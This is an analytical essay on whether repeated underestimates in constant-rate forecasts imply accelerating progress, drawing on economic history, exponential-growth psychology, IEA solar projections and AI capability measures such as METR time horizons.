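# Inferring accelerating progress from forecasts that keep underestimating it

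## The argument and the terms it uses

People who forecast technology, economic output or human lifespans often assume that progress will continue at a constant rate. Such a *constant-rate forecast* adds the same amount, or the same percentage, of progress in each future period. Sometimes the outcome exceeds the forecast, the forecaster makes a new forecast on the same assumption, and the next outcome exceeds that one too. After a few such underestimates, it is natural to suspect that progress is accelerating and that the forecasters have failed to notice.

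Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can look too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a set of forecasts for the year. By the following month, the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

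Written out, the suspicion is a short argument:

1. Forecasters assumed that progress would continue at a constant rate.
2. Outcomes repeatedly exceeded their forecasts.
3. Therefore the rate of progress is rising.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. A constant-rate forecast assumes a particular rate as well as that the rate will not change. A forecaster who starts with too low a rate will keep underestimating progress even if progress is not accelerating.

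### Terms, with one set of numbers

Suppose that some measure of a technology stands at 100 today and has been gaining 10 units a year. A forecaster who expects those gains to continue predicts 130 for three years from now. The *origin* is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast, here today. The *lead time*, h, is the time from the origin to the date forecast, here 3 years. The forecast is the level at the origin plus h times the yearly gain, or 100 + 3 × 10 = 130.

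The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecast for year 3 is 130 and the measure reaches 136, the error is 6. A positive error means the forecaster underestimated progress.

It is important to distinguish two rates of progress. The *assumed rate* is the rate the forecaster builds into the forecast. The *rate at the origin* is the actual rate when the forecaster makes the forecast. Both are 10 in the example, but they can differ. A forecaster who relies on a long-run average, or on data a few years old, might assume 8 units a year while the measure is gaining 10.

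*Acceleration* is a rise in the rate of progress, measured on a stated scale. The scale matters because a series that goes from 100 to 110 to 120 is steady in units but slowing in percentages, with a gain of 10 percent followed by one of about 9 percent. A *one-time speed-up* is a single rise in the rate, after which the new rate stays constant.

The table shows three possible paths for the measure from year 0. On the steady path, it keeps gaining 10 units a year. With a one-time speed-up, the gain jumps to 12 and stays there. With continuing acceleration, the gain is 11 in the first year, 12 in the second, 13 in the third and so on.

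| Year | Steady rate | One-time speed-up | Continuing acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 112 | 111 |
| 2 | 120 | 124 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 136 | 136 |
| 4 | 140 | 148 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | 165 |
| 10 | 200 | 220 | 255 |

The steady column is also the constant-rate forecast from year 0, which assumes a gain of 10 units a year. In year 3, that forecast is off by 6 under both the one-time speed-up and the continuing acceleration. The same error can occur when the pace doesn't change. If a forecaster assumes 8 units a year, the forecast for year 3 is 124, but the measure keeps gaining 10 a year and reaches 130.

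### Why the argument is attractive

Anyone describing past progress can choose the start date, measure and curve that suit their story. A forecaster who has published a number can no longer make those choices, so when the outcome exceeds the forecast, nobody can say the forecaster fitted it to the result.

Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about how much a successful prediction adds to the support for a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it ("accommodation"). Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why this view is appealing. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses that the 100th will be heads. Another names the same 100 results before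 any toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would put more trust in the second person's prediction for the last toss, although both people gave the same sequence.

The forecasters committed in advance to a constant rate, and that forecast failed. The hypothesis that the rate is rising is usually proposed afterwards to explain the misses, which makes it an accommodation, so it does not earn this kind of credit. The early date of the forecast makes its failure hard to explain away, but it does not favor acceleration over any other explanation that would also have produced a higher number.

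Accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to data already known, need not undermine the hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that predicting data gives a hypothesis no special support. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some prior ground for it, and that this ground supports the hypothesis regardless of when it was proposed. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober identify the danger as overfitting, which means tailoring a theory so closely to known data, accidents included, that it predicts new data badly. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when a method fails to guard against this.

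On either account, someone who believes in acceleration can still usefully give a reason for expecting it that does not depend on the misses, or make a new forecast that risks being wrong, as the constant-rate forecaster did. In year 3 of the table, for example, someone who thinks the gains are growing by one unit a year should predict 165 for year 5. Someone who thinks there was a single jump should predict 160, so the year 5 result will show that at least one of them was wrong.

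### Two early statements

Complaints about timid forecasts long predate the current debate about AI. In *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser (1967) wrote that whenever someone compares past predictions of the speed and size of aircraft, the power of engines and the range of radars with what happened, the engineers and scientists turn out to have been conservative. According to Clauser, the problems in front of them look so hard that they "flinch from predicting ever-accelerating progress" and imagine a natural barrier that will make progress level off. The passage comes from the report of a National Academy of Sciences study group, and Richard Rhodes reprinted it in his anthology *Visions of Technology*.

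The economist Simon Kuznets made a similar point in his lectures on economic growth at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. The source is an anecdote with which Robert Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, closed a conference talk. Economists in 1850, Kuznets told his students, wrote that the progress of the previous decade had been too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same about the previous fifty years. Science fiction writers came closer, but even they were too pessimistic: Jules Verne foresaw a trip to the moon without conceiving of the technology that made it possible. (Fogel's wording leaves it unclear whether the part about the pessimism of science fiction is Kuznets's remark or his own addition.)

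Both passages fit the argument from missed forecasts to acceleration poorly, though they now read like early versions of it. Clauser's engineers expected a barrier, and Kuznets's economists expected progress to fall off. Neither group assumed a constant rate, so premise 1 is false of them, and their errors would have been positive even if progress had never changed pace. In the example, a forecaster who expects gains to shrink to 9, then 8, then 7 predicts 124 for year 3, while steady progress would give 130.

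These stories support a more modest lesson, close to the one Herman Kahn, founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, drew in *Forecasting the Future*. He held that simple extrapolation from current trends had in many cases beaten the predictions of very skilled scientists and engineers, as long as the trend included the current rate of innovation. On this view, assuming that a trend will continue corrects excessive caution, whereas people who infer acceleration from missed forecasts blame that assumption for the error.

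Fogel also gives a forecast of his own that does meet premise 1. Around 2000 he told an audience at Peking University that China would be consuming 45 million cars a year by 2025. He based this on how American car demand had historically responded to rising income, and on Chinese growth of about 6 percent a year. By 2004 he suspected that the figure would prove too low, because Chinese growth had averaged more than 6 percent. Growth did not have to accelerate for that to happen; it only had to be faster than he had assumed. Chinese car sales in 2025 were well below 45 million, so the forecast was too high, not too low as he had suspected.

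Forecasts can also err on the high side. Fogel recalls that people in the 1960s and 1970s made a game of guessing when Soviet income per person would overtake American income, and that in the 1980s they did the same with Japan. The Soviet guesses wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had the faster long-term growth rate. Anyone who collects only the pessimistic forecasts will conclude that forecasters are consistently pessimistic, and Clauser says "invariably" without giving a count of the predictions behind the claim.

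The sign of the error can also depend on the lead time. The blog Isegoria reproduces a passage on this from *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a 1950s text by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. According to the text, even first-rate engineers expect to apply new ideas sooner than they can, and underestimate how fast long-term development is proceeding. Its example is the electronic computer. Between 1945 and 1947 many competent engineers promised wonderful machines within a year or two, but by 1949 they had built only modest ones. The delay became a joke, and some engineers boasted that they were reliable because they always gave the same answer, 18 months. Yet by 1951 almost all of the better machines were working well, and some five years later buyers could get off-the-shelf computers that outperformed the wildest extrapolations of 1946.

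### Three conclusions that people run together

A run of positive errors can lead people to any of three claims:

- Progress was faster than forecast.
- Progress has sped up.
- Progress will go on speeding up.

Each claim requires more evidence than the one before it. Showing that progress was faster than forecast requires only the forecast and the outcome on the same measure, whatever the forecaster assumed. The cases of Clauser's engineers and Kuznets's economists easily meet this standard, if Clauser and Kuznets described them fairly.

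To show that progress has sped up, one must compare the rates in two periods on the same scale. No forecasts are needed. In the example, a gain of 10 in the year before the origin and gains of 12 afterwards would show a speed-up. The forecaster who assumed 8 would find a gain of 10 on both sides of the origin, and so no speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested AI progress directly, by fitting competing curves to the trends themselves, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

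It is harder to tell whether progress will keep speeding up, because past rates do not settle it. In the table, the one-time speed-up and the continuing acceleration both reach 136 in year 3, but they are 35 units apart by year 10. If the measurements are good, yearly figures would help distinguish them, since the one-time speed-up produces gains of 12, 12 and 12, while the continuing acceleration produces gains of 11, 12 and 13. But even if the record clearly shows rising gains, they could level off in year 4. Ruling that out requires an explanation of what is causing the rise and why that cause will last.

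Growth in postwar Europe did speed up, but the faster pace did not last. Fogel puts the long-term growth of income per person at about 1.9 percent a year, and Western Europe's in the decades after the war at about 3.8 percent. Pessimists had badly underestimated this growth. Economists later attributed it to factors including lower trade barriers, reconstruction aid and the chance to catch up after the war, and at least the last two of these were bound to run out. By 2004 Fogel did not expect average growth above 2 percent a year in the large Western economies.

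In *Kurzweilomics* (2005), the economist Arnold Kling moves through all three claims in a few paragraphs. He opens with the Kuznets anecdote and then turns to American labour productivity (output per worker). The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, were assuming growth of 1.6 percent a year, which was also the average from 1960 to 1992. But growth had risen to more than 3 percent in the late 1990s and about 3.8 percent from 2001 to 2004. So far, this is good evidence that productivity growth had exceeded the trustees' assumption and had sped up.

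Kling then borrows a claim from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade, and infers that productivity growth would double with it. Starting from 3.5 percent in the decade to 2005, that gives 7 percent in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. Kling presents these figures as conditional on Kurzweil being right, and he voices doubts about AI, but he also calls the recent data "reasonably consistent" with an economy growing fast enough to outpace the cost of Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans. The data covered about a decade of faster growth, which could not show that the growth rate would double again. American productivity growth has since come nowhere near 7 percent.

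## Constant on one scale, accelerating on another

Every path in the table above shows progress in units gained per year. But computing power, infections and solar capacity can grow by a steady percentage for long stretches. For these quantities, forecasting the same number of units each year is very different from forecasting the same percentage each year. We therefore have to choose a scale before we can say whether progress held steady or sped up.

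A measure that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 in successive years doubles every year, so its *doubling time* is constant at one year. A forecaster who expects each year's increase to match the previous one will still underestimate it. When the measure reaches 8, it has just risen by 4, so the forecaster predicts 12, but the outcome is 16. The latest increase is now 8, so the next forecast is 24, but the outcome is 32. Both forecasts are 25 percent too low, and so is every later one as long as the doubling continues.

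If a measure multiplies by g each year, this forecaster falls short by (1 − 1/g)² of the outcome. The shortfall is 25 percent when the measure doubles each year, but less than 1 percent when it grows 10 percent a year, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

The series accelerates in raw units, because its yearly increases are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is a straight line. A series can also speed up on one scale while slowing on the other. The series 100, 120, 142, 166 gains 20, then 22, then 24 units, but its growth rate falls from 20 percent to about 18 and then 17. A smoothly changing quantity y accelerates in raw units when y″ is positive, but on the logarithmic scale only when y″ is greater than (y′)²/y.

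Any series that keeps rising is a straight line on some scale, such as one that labels each level with the date the series reached it.

The sign of a forecast error is the same on every scale that keeps the order of the values. For example, an outcome of 16 is higher than a forecast of 12 both in raw units and in logarithms. A run of underestimates is therefore no evidence about the scale on which progress accelerated, if it did.

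The size of the errors is more informative. Steady exponential growth produces a constant percentage shortfall. But if the growth factor itself rises each year, as in 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, the same forecaster falls short by 50 percent, then 58, then 65.

### Kurzweil's two claims

The best-known argument about forecasters and exponential growth comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, from whom Kling borrowed the doubling of innovation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that most long-range forecasts badly underestimate technology because people take an "intuitive linear" view, assuming that the pace they have recently experienced will continue. He thought this mistake was easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight. In his view, technology has historically grown exponentially, with computing power, for example, multiplying by a constant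 factor in each period.

Kurzweil also claimed that the exponential rate itself rises, which he called "double" exponential growth. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and the points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale. By his account the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He attributed this to feedback, in which better tools help people build the next tools and cheaper computing leads people to put more resources into improving it.

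Claims of exponential and double exponential growth are easy to confuse because "the rate of change is accelerating" describes both. Exponential growth accelerates in raw units but not on a logarithmic scale, while double exponential growth accelerates on both.

Linear forecasts that fall short are evidence only that people think linearly about exponential trends. The forecaster who predicted 12 and then 24 was wrong every year even though the doubling time never changed. Testing whether the exponential rate is rising requires a forecaster who already assumes exponential growth. By Kurzweil's figures, someone in 1950 who expected computing to keep doubling every three years would have predicted about a 40-fold improvement by 1966, but it doubled every two years and improved 256-fold. Linear thinking cannot explain that gap, though a one-time speed-up in 1950 could. Kurzweil's case for a rate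 that keeps rising therefore depends on the later change in doubling time, from two years to one.

Kurzweil's most quoted prediction, that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, also depends on the rising rate. If the pace doubles every decade, the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times and so on, and the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. A "year of progress" is much less well defined than calculations per dollar, because it depends on how often "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, occur and on which changes Kurzweil counts as one.

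Some forecasts of exponential growth also get called "linear." Kling discussed an assumption that productivity grows 1.6 percent a year, which would double it about every 44 years. A passage quoted in a reader's comment at Econlib (2005) suggests that Kurzweil would call this assumption intuitive linear thinking.

A recent blog post, *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, applies the point about linear thinking to AI and gives solar power as a precedent. It cites a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do, and its argument works even if that doubling time never shortens.

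### How people extend exponential series

Psychologists have studied people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth since the 1970s. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 results with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it with a factor of αe^(βb), where β was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.72 a year and reaches about 22,000 five years later. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue it with a factor of only 1.22 and reach about 400. A straight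 line that repeats the last increase, 93, would reach 613, so people can underestimate even linear growth. Seeing more of the series does not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series*.

Inverting the series does help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, like land per person as population grows. About a quarter of those asked to predict a value now got it right, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65.

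*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports a later test with 459 students at Swiss universities during the first Covid lockdown. One group was told that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26 percent a day, and was asked how many people would be infected after 30 days. The correct answer is about 1 million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90 percent of the group guessed too low. A second group was told that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and its median answer was 256,000. Two other groups estimated how long it would take to reach 1 million infections, and the median answer in both was 30 days, which is correct.

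The median guess of 15,000 is well above the linear estimate. Adding the first day's increase 30 times gives fewer than 9,000 infections. Growth of about 9.5 percent a day would produce the median guess, so these students seem more likely to have assumed exponential growth at too low a rate than linear growth.

Other experiments changed the axis of a graph. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that people extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic axis should help because it turns an exponential curve into a straight line, but the evidence is mixed. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people underestimated growth on the linear scale and slightly overestimated it on the logarithmic one.

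*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful result for judging whether forecasts that are too low imply acceleration. The researchers showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. On linear axes people guessed too low, and on logarithmic axes they came close for the slowest outbreak. To imitate Covid, the researchers made the growth rate fall throughout, from 100 percent a day at the start to between 22 and 29 percent at the end. The volunteers therefore underestimated outbreaks whose growth was slowing on a logarithmic scale.

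### Solar power

The people in these experiments answered quickly and without calculators, but some professional forecasters, who have time and spreadsheets, have made errors that look much the same. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year, and its solar projections are notorious for being too low.

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern in a chart by Auke Hoekstra. Each edition of the IEA's main scenario starts from the latest data, then shows yearly installations staying at about that level. In effect, the scenario was a constant-rate forecast of total capacity, adding roughly the same number of gigawatts (GW) each year.

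Some editions had more cautious forecasts, in which yearly additions fell. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the main scenario of the 2018 edition had yearly additions declining to 90 GW by 2035, from 97 GW in 2017. The IEA's shorter-term forecasts for all renewables also had additions falling. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* shows that after a record 153 GW in 2015, the agency expected 148, 134 and 131 GW in the following three years.

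The figures for the older editions come from critics. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, compares the projections for 2015 in the 2002–2010 editions with the outcome. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports a study of the total that the 2010 edition projected for 2024. The recent outcomes in the table come from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), published by IEA-PVPS, a solar research programme linked to the IEA.

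| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Passed in January 2015; 2,276 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions declining to 90 GW by 2035 | 698 GW added in 2025 |

The IEA presents these as scenarios that follow from a set of policies, not as predictions. That is a fair defence of the agency, but the numbers were far too low as forecasts, which is how people used them.

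Solar growth was accelerating when measured in gigawatts. The IEA's 2019 commentary *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* put yearly additions at less than 20 GW in 2010, 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017. By 2025 they were about 700 GW.

The percentage growth rate fell. The IEA's commentary says that total capacity rose tenfold from 2010 to 2017, which is about 39 percent a year. From 180 GW in January 2015 to 2,276 GW at the end of 2024, growth averaged about 29 percent a year. The doubling time went from roughly 2.1 years to 2.7. (The two periods overlap, which makes the averages look closer than they would otherwise be.)

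The growth rate did not fall steadily. Calculated from the IEA-PVPS figures, capacity growth was about 25 percent in 2022, 38 percent in 2023, 36 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025. Growth therefore sped up on the logarithmic scale in 2023, then slowed over the next two years.

Forecasters could therefore have erred in either direction. Total capacity was about 400 GW at the end of 2017. Someone who expected another tenfold rise over the next seven years would have predicted 4,000 GW for the end of 2024, but the actual figure was 2,276 GW. That exponential forecast would have been much too high, while the IEA's flat forecast for the same years was much too low. The title of the IEA's commentary shows that its analysts had noticed the exponential growth, but they doubted that it could continue. They were partly right on the percentage scale.

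Additions may now be falling for the first time in over two decades. The trade association SolarPower Europe forecasts that they will drop by 8 percent in 2026, to 612 GW, mainly because of policy changes in China, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*. The association counts 664 GW for 2025, somewhat less than IEA-PVPS. It has also cut its forecast of total capacity at the end of the decade from 7.1 to 6.6 terawatts, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Even the lower figure implies that total capacity will grow by about 17 percent a year from 2025.

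### Test scores

Gigawatts and years of life are at least natural units. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are harder to interpret because nobody knows how much ability an extra point represents.

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year and its score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, score = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))). This S-shaped curve is common in the theory of testing. With the difficulty set at 0, a forecaster who predicts that each year's gain in score will equal the previous year's gets the following results.

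| Year | Ability | Score (%) | Forecast (%) | Forecast error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 1.8 | | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7 | | |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9 | 7.7 | +4.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9 | 19.1 | +7.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0 | 41.9 | +8.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1 | 96.2 | −8.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3 | 103.1 | −7.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2 | 102.4 | −4.2 |

Ability rises at a constant pace, but the score rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. In years 2 to 4 the forecaster keeps underestimating progress and might announce that AI is accelerating. From year 6 the forecasts are too high, and the same person might announce that AI progress has stalled.

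Conversely, if the score rises by a steady 10 points a year, the logistic curve implies that ability grows about twice as fast while the score goes from 10 to 20 percent as it does from 40 to 50 percent. Whether ability or score grows steadily depends on the curve, and the right curve cannot be determined from the scores alone.

### Is there any scale for AI capability?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every existing measure of AI capability. Saying that AI is accelerating requires an *interval scale*, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero. Lewis argues that AI capability has neither an interval scale nor a true zero.

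His argument depends on two links, one from the score to the skill that the test measures, and one from that skill to what people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but concluding that the first is 50 percent better would be absurd. That would require both links to be almost exact, as they are for sprinters, whose speed is close to what people mean by "fast".

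The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 50 benchmarks into one number for each model, uses the same logistic curve as the example above. Going from 27 to 50 percent on a typical benchmark therefore counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27 to 88 percent counts as three. Lewis objects that these intervals come from the assumed curve. Epoch AI's own comparison found that a clipped straight line fits the scores about equally well. He accepts that swapping the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The bigger problem, for him, is that even a perfect scale of answering benchmark questions need not be a scale of capability. (He also argues that the models shape the benchmarks that test them.)

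METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. It has a natural unit and a true zero. But Lewis points out that it rises exponentially with the plain score on METR's tasks, doubling for about every 6 percentage points gained. If the score rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, which is why one popular graph of AI progress can look like a gentle line while another shoots upwards. Lewis regards them as essentially the same graph with different vertical axes.

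Treating hours as units of capability also has strange results. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5, though it was only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds the logarithmic scale more natural because the time people need for a task seems to rise very steeply as the task gets harder, but he admits that this is partly a matter of taste.

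I think Lewis is right that nobody has a scale for capability in general, though he may overstate how little we can say without one.

 

He concedes that people can often roughly rank gaps by size. Most would agree, for instance, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the one between the United States and Iceland. Dates can also be compared without choosing a scale for progress. If a forecaster expects a model to pass some test in 2028 and one passes it in 2026, progress was faster than forecast.

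The best reply to Lewis is to ask about a specific measure that matters for some decision, rather than about capability in general. For example, a grid operator connecting new solar plants needs to know how many gigawatts are added each year, and by that measure solar accelerated enormously. An investor who valued solar companies on the assumption of 39 percent annual growth needs to know the percentage growth rate, which fell. They can both be right about whether solar accelerated, because each has a reason for using a particular scale.

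Lewis holds a similar view. He advises people to "deflate to specifics", for example by replacing a question about AI and cybersecurity with questions about incidents, insurance premiums and known software flaws. He thinks economic measures are the least bad summary, because it is much more obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why a capability index reaching 300 would.

However, this reply works only if the measure is the thing that matters and not a stand-in for it. The time horizon is not necessarily an economic measure, even though it is counted in hours of work and employers pay for labour by the hour. By Lewis's account, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20 percent loss of productivity to a 20 percent gain. He also notes that the revenue of AI companies has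 grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to see. An investor and a labour ministry could therefore disagree about whether AI progress sped up over the same years.

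## The three parts of a forecast error

The choice of scale determines what counts as acceleration, but it does not explain why a particular forecast fell short. A constant-rate forecast can be wrong if the forecaster misjudges the starting level or the rate of progress, or if the rate later changes. Some algebra separates these three sources of error.

Let L be the true level at the origin and r the rate at the origin. The forecaster believes that the level is L′ and assumes a rate of r′, so the forecast for lead time h is L′ + r′h. If progress kept exactly the pace it had at the origin, the outcome would be L + rh. Write A(h) for the amount by which the real outcome exceeds that. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives:

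forecast error = (L − L′) + h × (r − r′) + A(h)

The *level gap*, L − L′, is positive when the measure was already higher than the forecaster believed. The *rate gap*, r − r′, is positive when progress was already faster than the forecaster assumed, and it adds to the error every year. *Later acceleration*, A(h), is the progress after the origin beyond what the rate at the origin would have produced. It is negative if progress slows, and it is the only part of the error that concerns acceleration after the forecast.

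The equation holds for any series and any constant-rate forecast, because A(h) is the part of the error that the level gap and the rate gap don't account for. It also holds on a logarithmic scale, with levels in logarithms and rates in percentages.

Suppose the rate rises steadily by c units a year each year. After h years it is r + ch, so its average over the period is r + ½ch, and later acceleration adds ½ch² to the error. The level gap adds the same amount at every lead time, while the rate gap's contribution grows in proportion to h and that of steady acceleration in proportion to h². If the forecaster starts 2 units too low, assumes a rate 2 units a year too low and overlooks that the rate rises by 2 units a year each year, the error after one year is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. After ten years it is 2 + 20 + 100 = 122.

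### The same split in the forecasting literature

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a closely related equation and tests it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. The forecaster in the paper starts from the latest recorded cost, so there is no level gap, and estimates the rate from the last m years of data. The error is then the lead time times the rate gap, plus the sum of all random shocks to the technology after the origin. Those shocks belong in A(h), so A(h) includes luck as well as acceleration.

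In the model, the true rate of progress never changes, but forecast errors still grow with the lead time. For a forecast h years ahead based on m years of data, the expected squared error, relative to the size of the yearly shocks, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m). The h term comes from accumulated shocks and the h²/m term from misjudging the rate, so with ten years of data the two contribute equally to the error of a forecast ten years ahead. Across many technologies, some forecasts are too high and others too low, but for any single technology, an error in the estimated rate pushes the forecasts for every lead time in the same direction.

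The economists Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, distinguish seven sources of forecast error. Faulty data at the origin correspond to the level gap, a model that is already wrong at the origin corresponds to the rate gap, and shifts during the forecast period correspond to later acceleration. They care most about whether the errors from a source average out to zero. Random shocks make forecasts less precise, but systematic error requires a source that keeps pushing forecasts in the same direction, which all three parts of the equation can do.

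### Wrong levels in practice

Forecasters sometimes revise their estimate of the starting level long after making a forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario that included a forecast of "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes research and development on AI software. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the same group, reports that uplift fell behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate for early 2025. Most of the overestimate was therefore a level gap, and the group's estimates for the end of 2025 were close to the scenario's starting level.

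*Uplift* also shows how differently the gaps behave. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that uplift minus 1 has a constant doubling time, subtracting 1 so that a useless tool counts as zero. It extends the trend until uplift reaches 20, when its authors expect that an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. The evidence suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, while one of the forecasters preferred 5 months. The update also notes that a bias in the estimates would not change the doubling time unless the bias had been growing.

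If the forecasters put the current level at half its true value, they will expect the threshold one doubling too late. That is an error of 3.6 or 5 months, depending on the doubling time, no matter how far away the threshold is. Disagreement about the rate shifts the expected date by 1.4 months for every doubling still to come. With four doublings to go, the shift is 5.6 months, which is more than the error from halving the level.

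### Two cases with the same two-year error

Suppose everyone knows that the measure stands at 100. In case A, progress is steady at 10 units a year, but the forecaster assumes 8. In case B, the forecaster correctly estimates a rate of 10 when making the forecast, but the rate then rises by 2 units a year.

| Lead time (years) | A: outcome | A: forecast | A: error | B: outcome | B: forecast | B: error |
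| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 108 | 2 | 111 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | 120 | 116 | 4 | 124 | 120 | 4 |
| 3 | 130 | 124 | 6 | 139 | 130 | 9 |

Two years out, both forecasters are short by 4. Collecting more two-year errors does not help tell A from B. If A's forecaster keeps assuming 8, and B's forecaster reads the new rate correctly each year and extends it, every later two-year forecast in both series will also be short by 4.

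The example also shows that errors at a fixed lead time need not grow when acceleration is steady. They grow if the forecaster fails to keep up, or if the acceleration increases.

### Comparing lead times

Forecasts made at the same origin for different lead times distinguish case A from case B. The error grows by 2 each year in A, while in B it grows by 3 between the first and second years and by 5 between the second and third. A level gap would not affect this comparison, because it adds the same amount to every error.

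With three equally spaced lead times, the test is to add the first and third errors and subtract twice the second, which cancels both level gaps and rate gaps. The result is 2 + 6 − 8 = 0 in A. In B it is 1 + 9 − 8 = 2, which is c.

Measurement noise does not cancel. If each outcome has an independent error of about 1 unit, the result of the calculation has an error of about 2.4 units, which is more than the acceleration in case B. Spacing the lead times further apart helps a great deal. At lead times of 5, 10 and 15 years, the same acceleration would produce a result of 50, with the same noise. But the forecaster has to wait 15 years, and the acceleration may not stay constant for that long.

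The test can also miss a one-time speed-up. If the yearly gain jumps from 10 to 12 at the origin and the forecaster assumes 10, the errors are 2, 4 and 6, as in case A. The test misses the jump because it only compares lead times after the origin, when the yearly gain is constant. Only the yearly gains from before the origin can distinguish this case from case A.

Farmer and Lafond's study is in effect a large-scale lead-time test. A model with constant rates and shocks that carry over somewhat from one year to the next matched the growth of the errors well, although before looking at the data they had thought it highly plausible that shocks would have very long-lasting effects, which would make errors grow faster than independent shocks do. They also note that squared errors can easily grow faster than h² when a technology's underlying rate varies.

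That result counts against treating acceleration as the default explanation for missed technology forecasts. It is weaker evidence about any one technology, because the test pools dozens of series, many with only 15 or 20 data points. Some of the series contain clear changes of trend, which the test did not model separately.

### Comparing successive assumed rates

A second test is to compare the rates a forecaster assumes at successive origins. In case A, the assumed rates are 8, 8 and 8. In case B, they are 10, 12 and 14, and the one-year forecast is still short by 1 each time. If a forecaster keeps raising the assumed rate to match current progress and still falls short by as much as before, the actual rate must keep rising.

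Both halves of that condition matter because assumed rates also rise when a forecaster is slowly learning about an old change. In that case, the errors shrink as the forecaster catches up.

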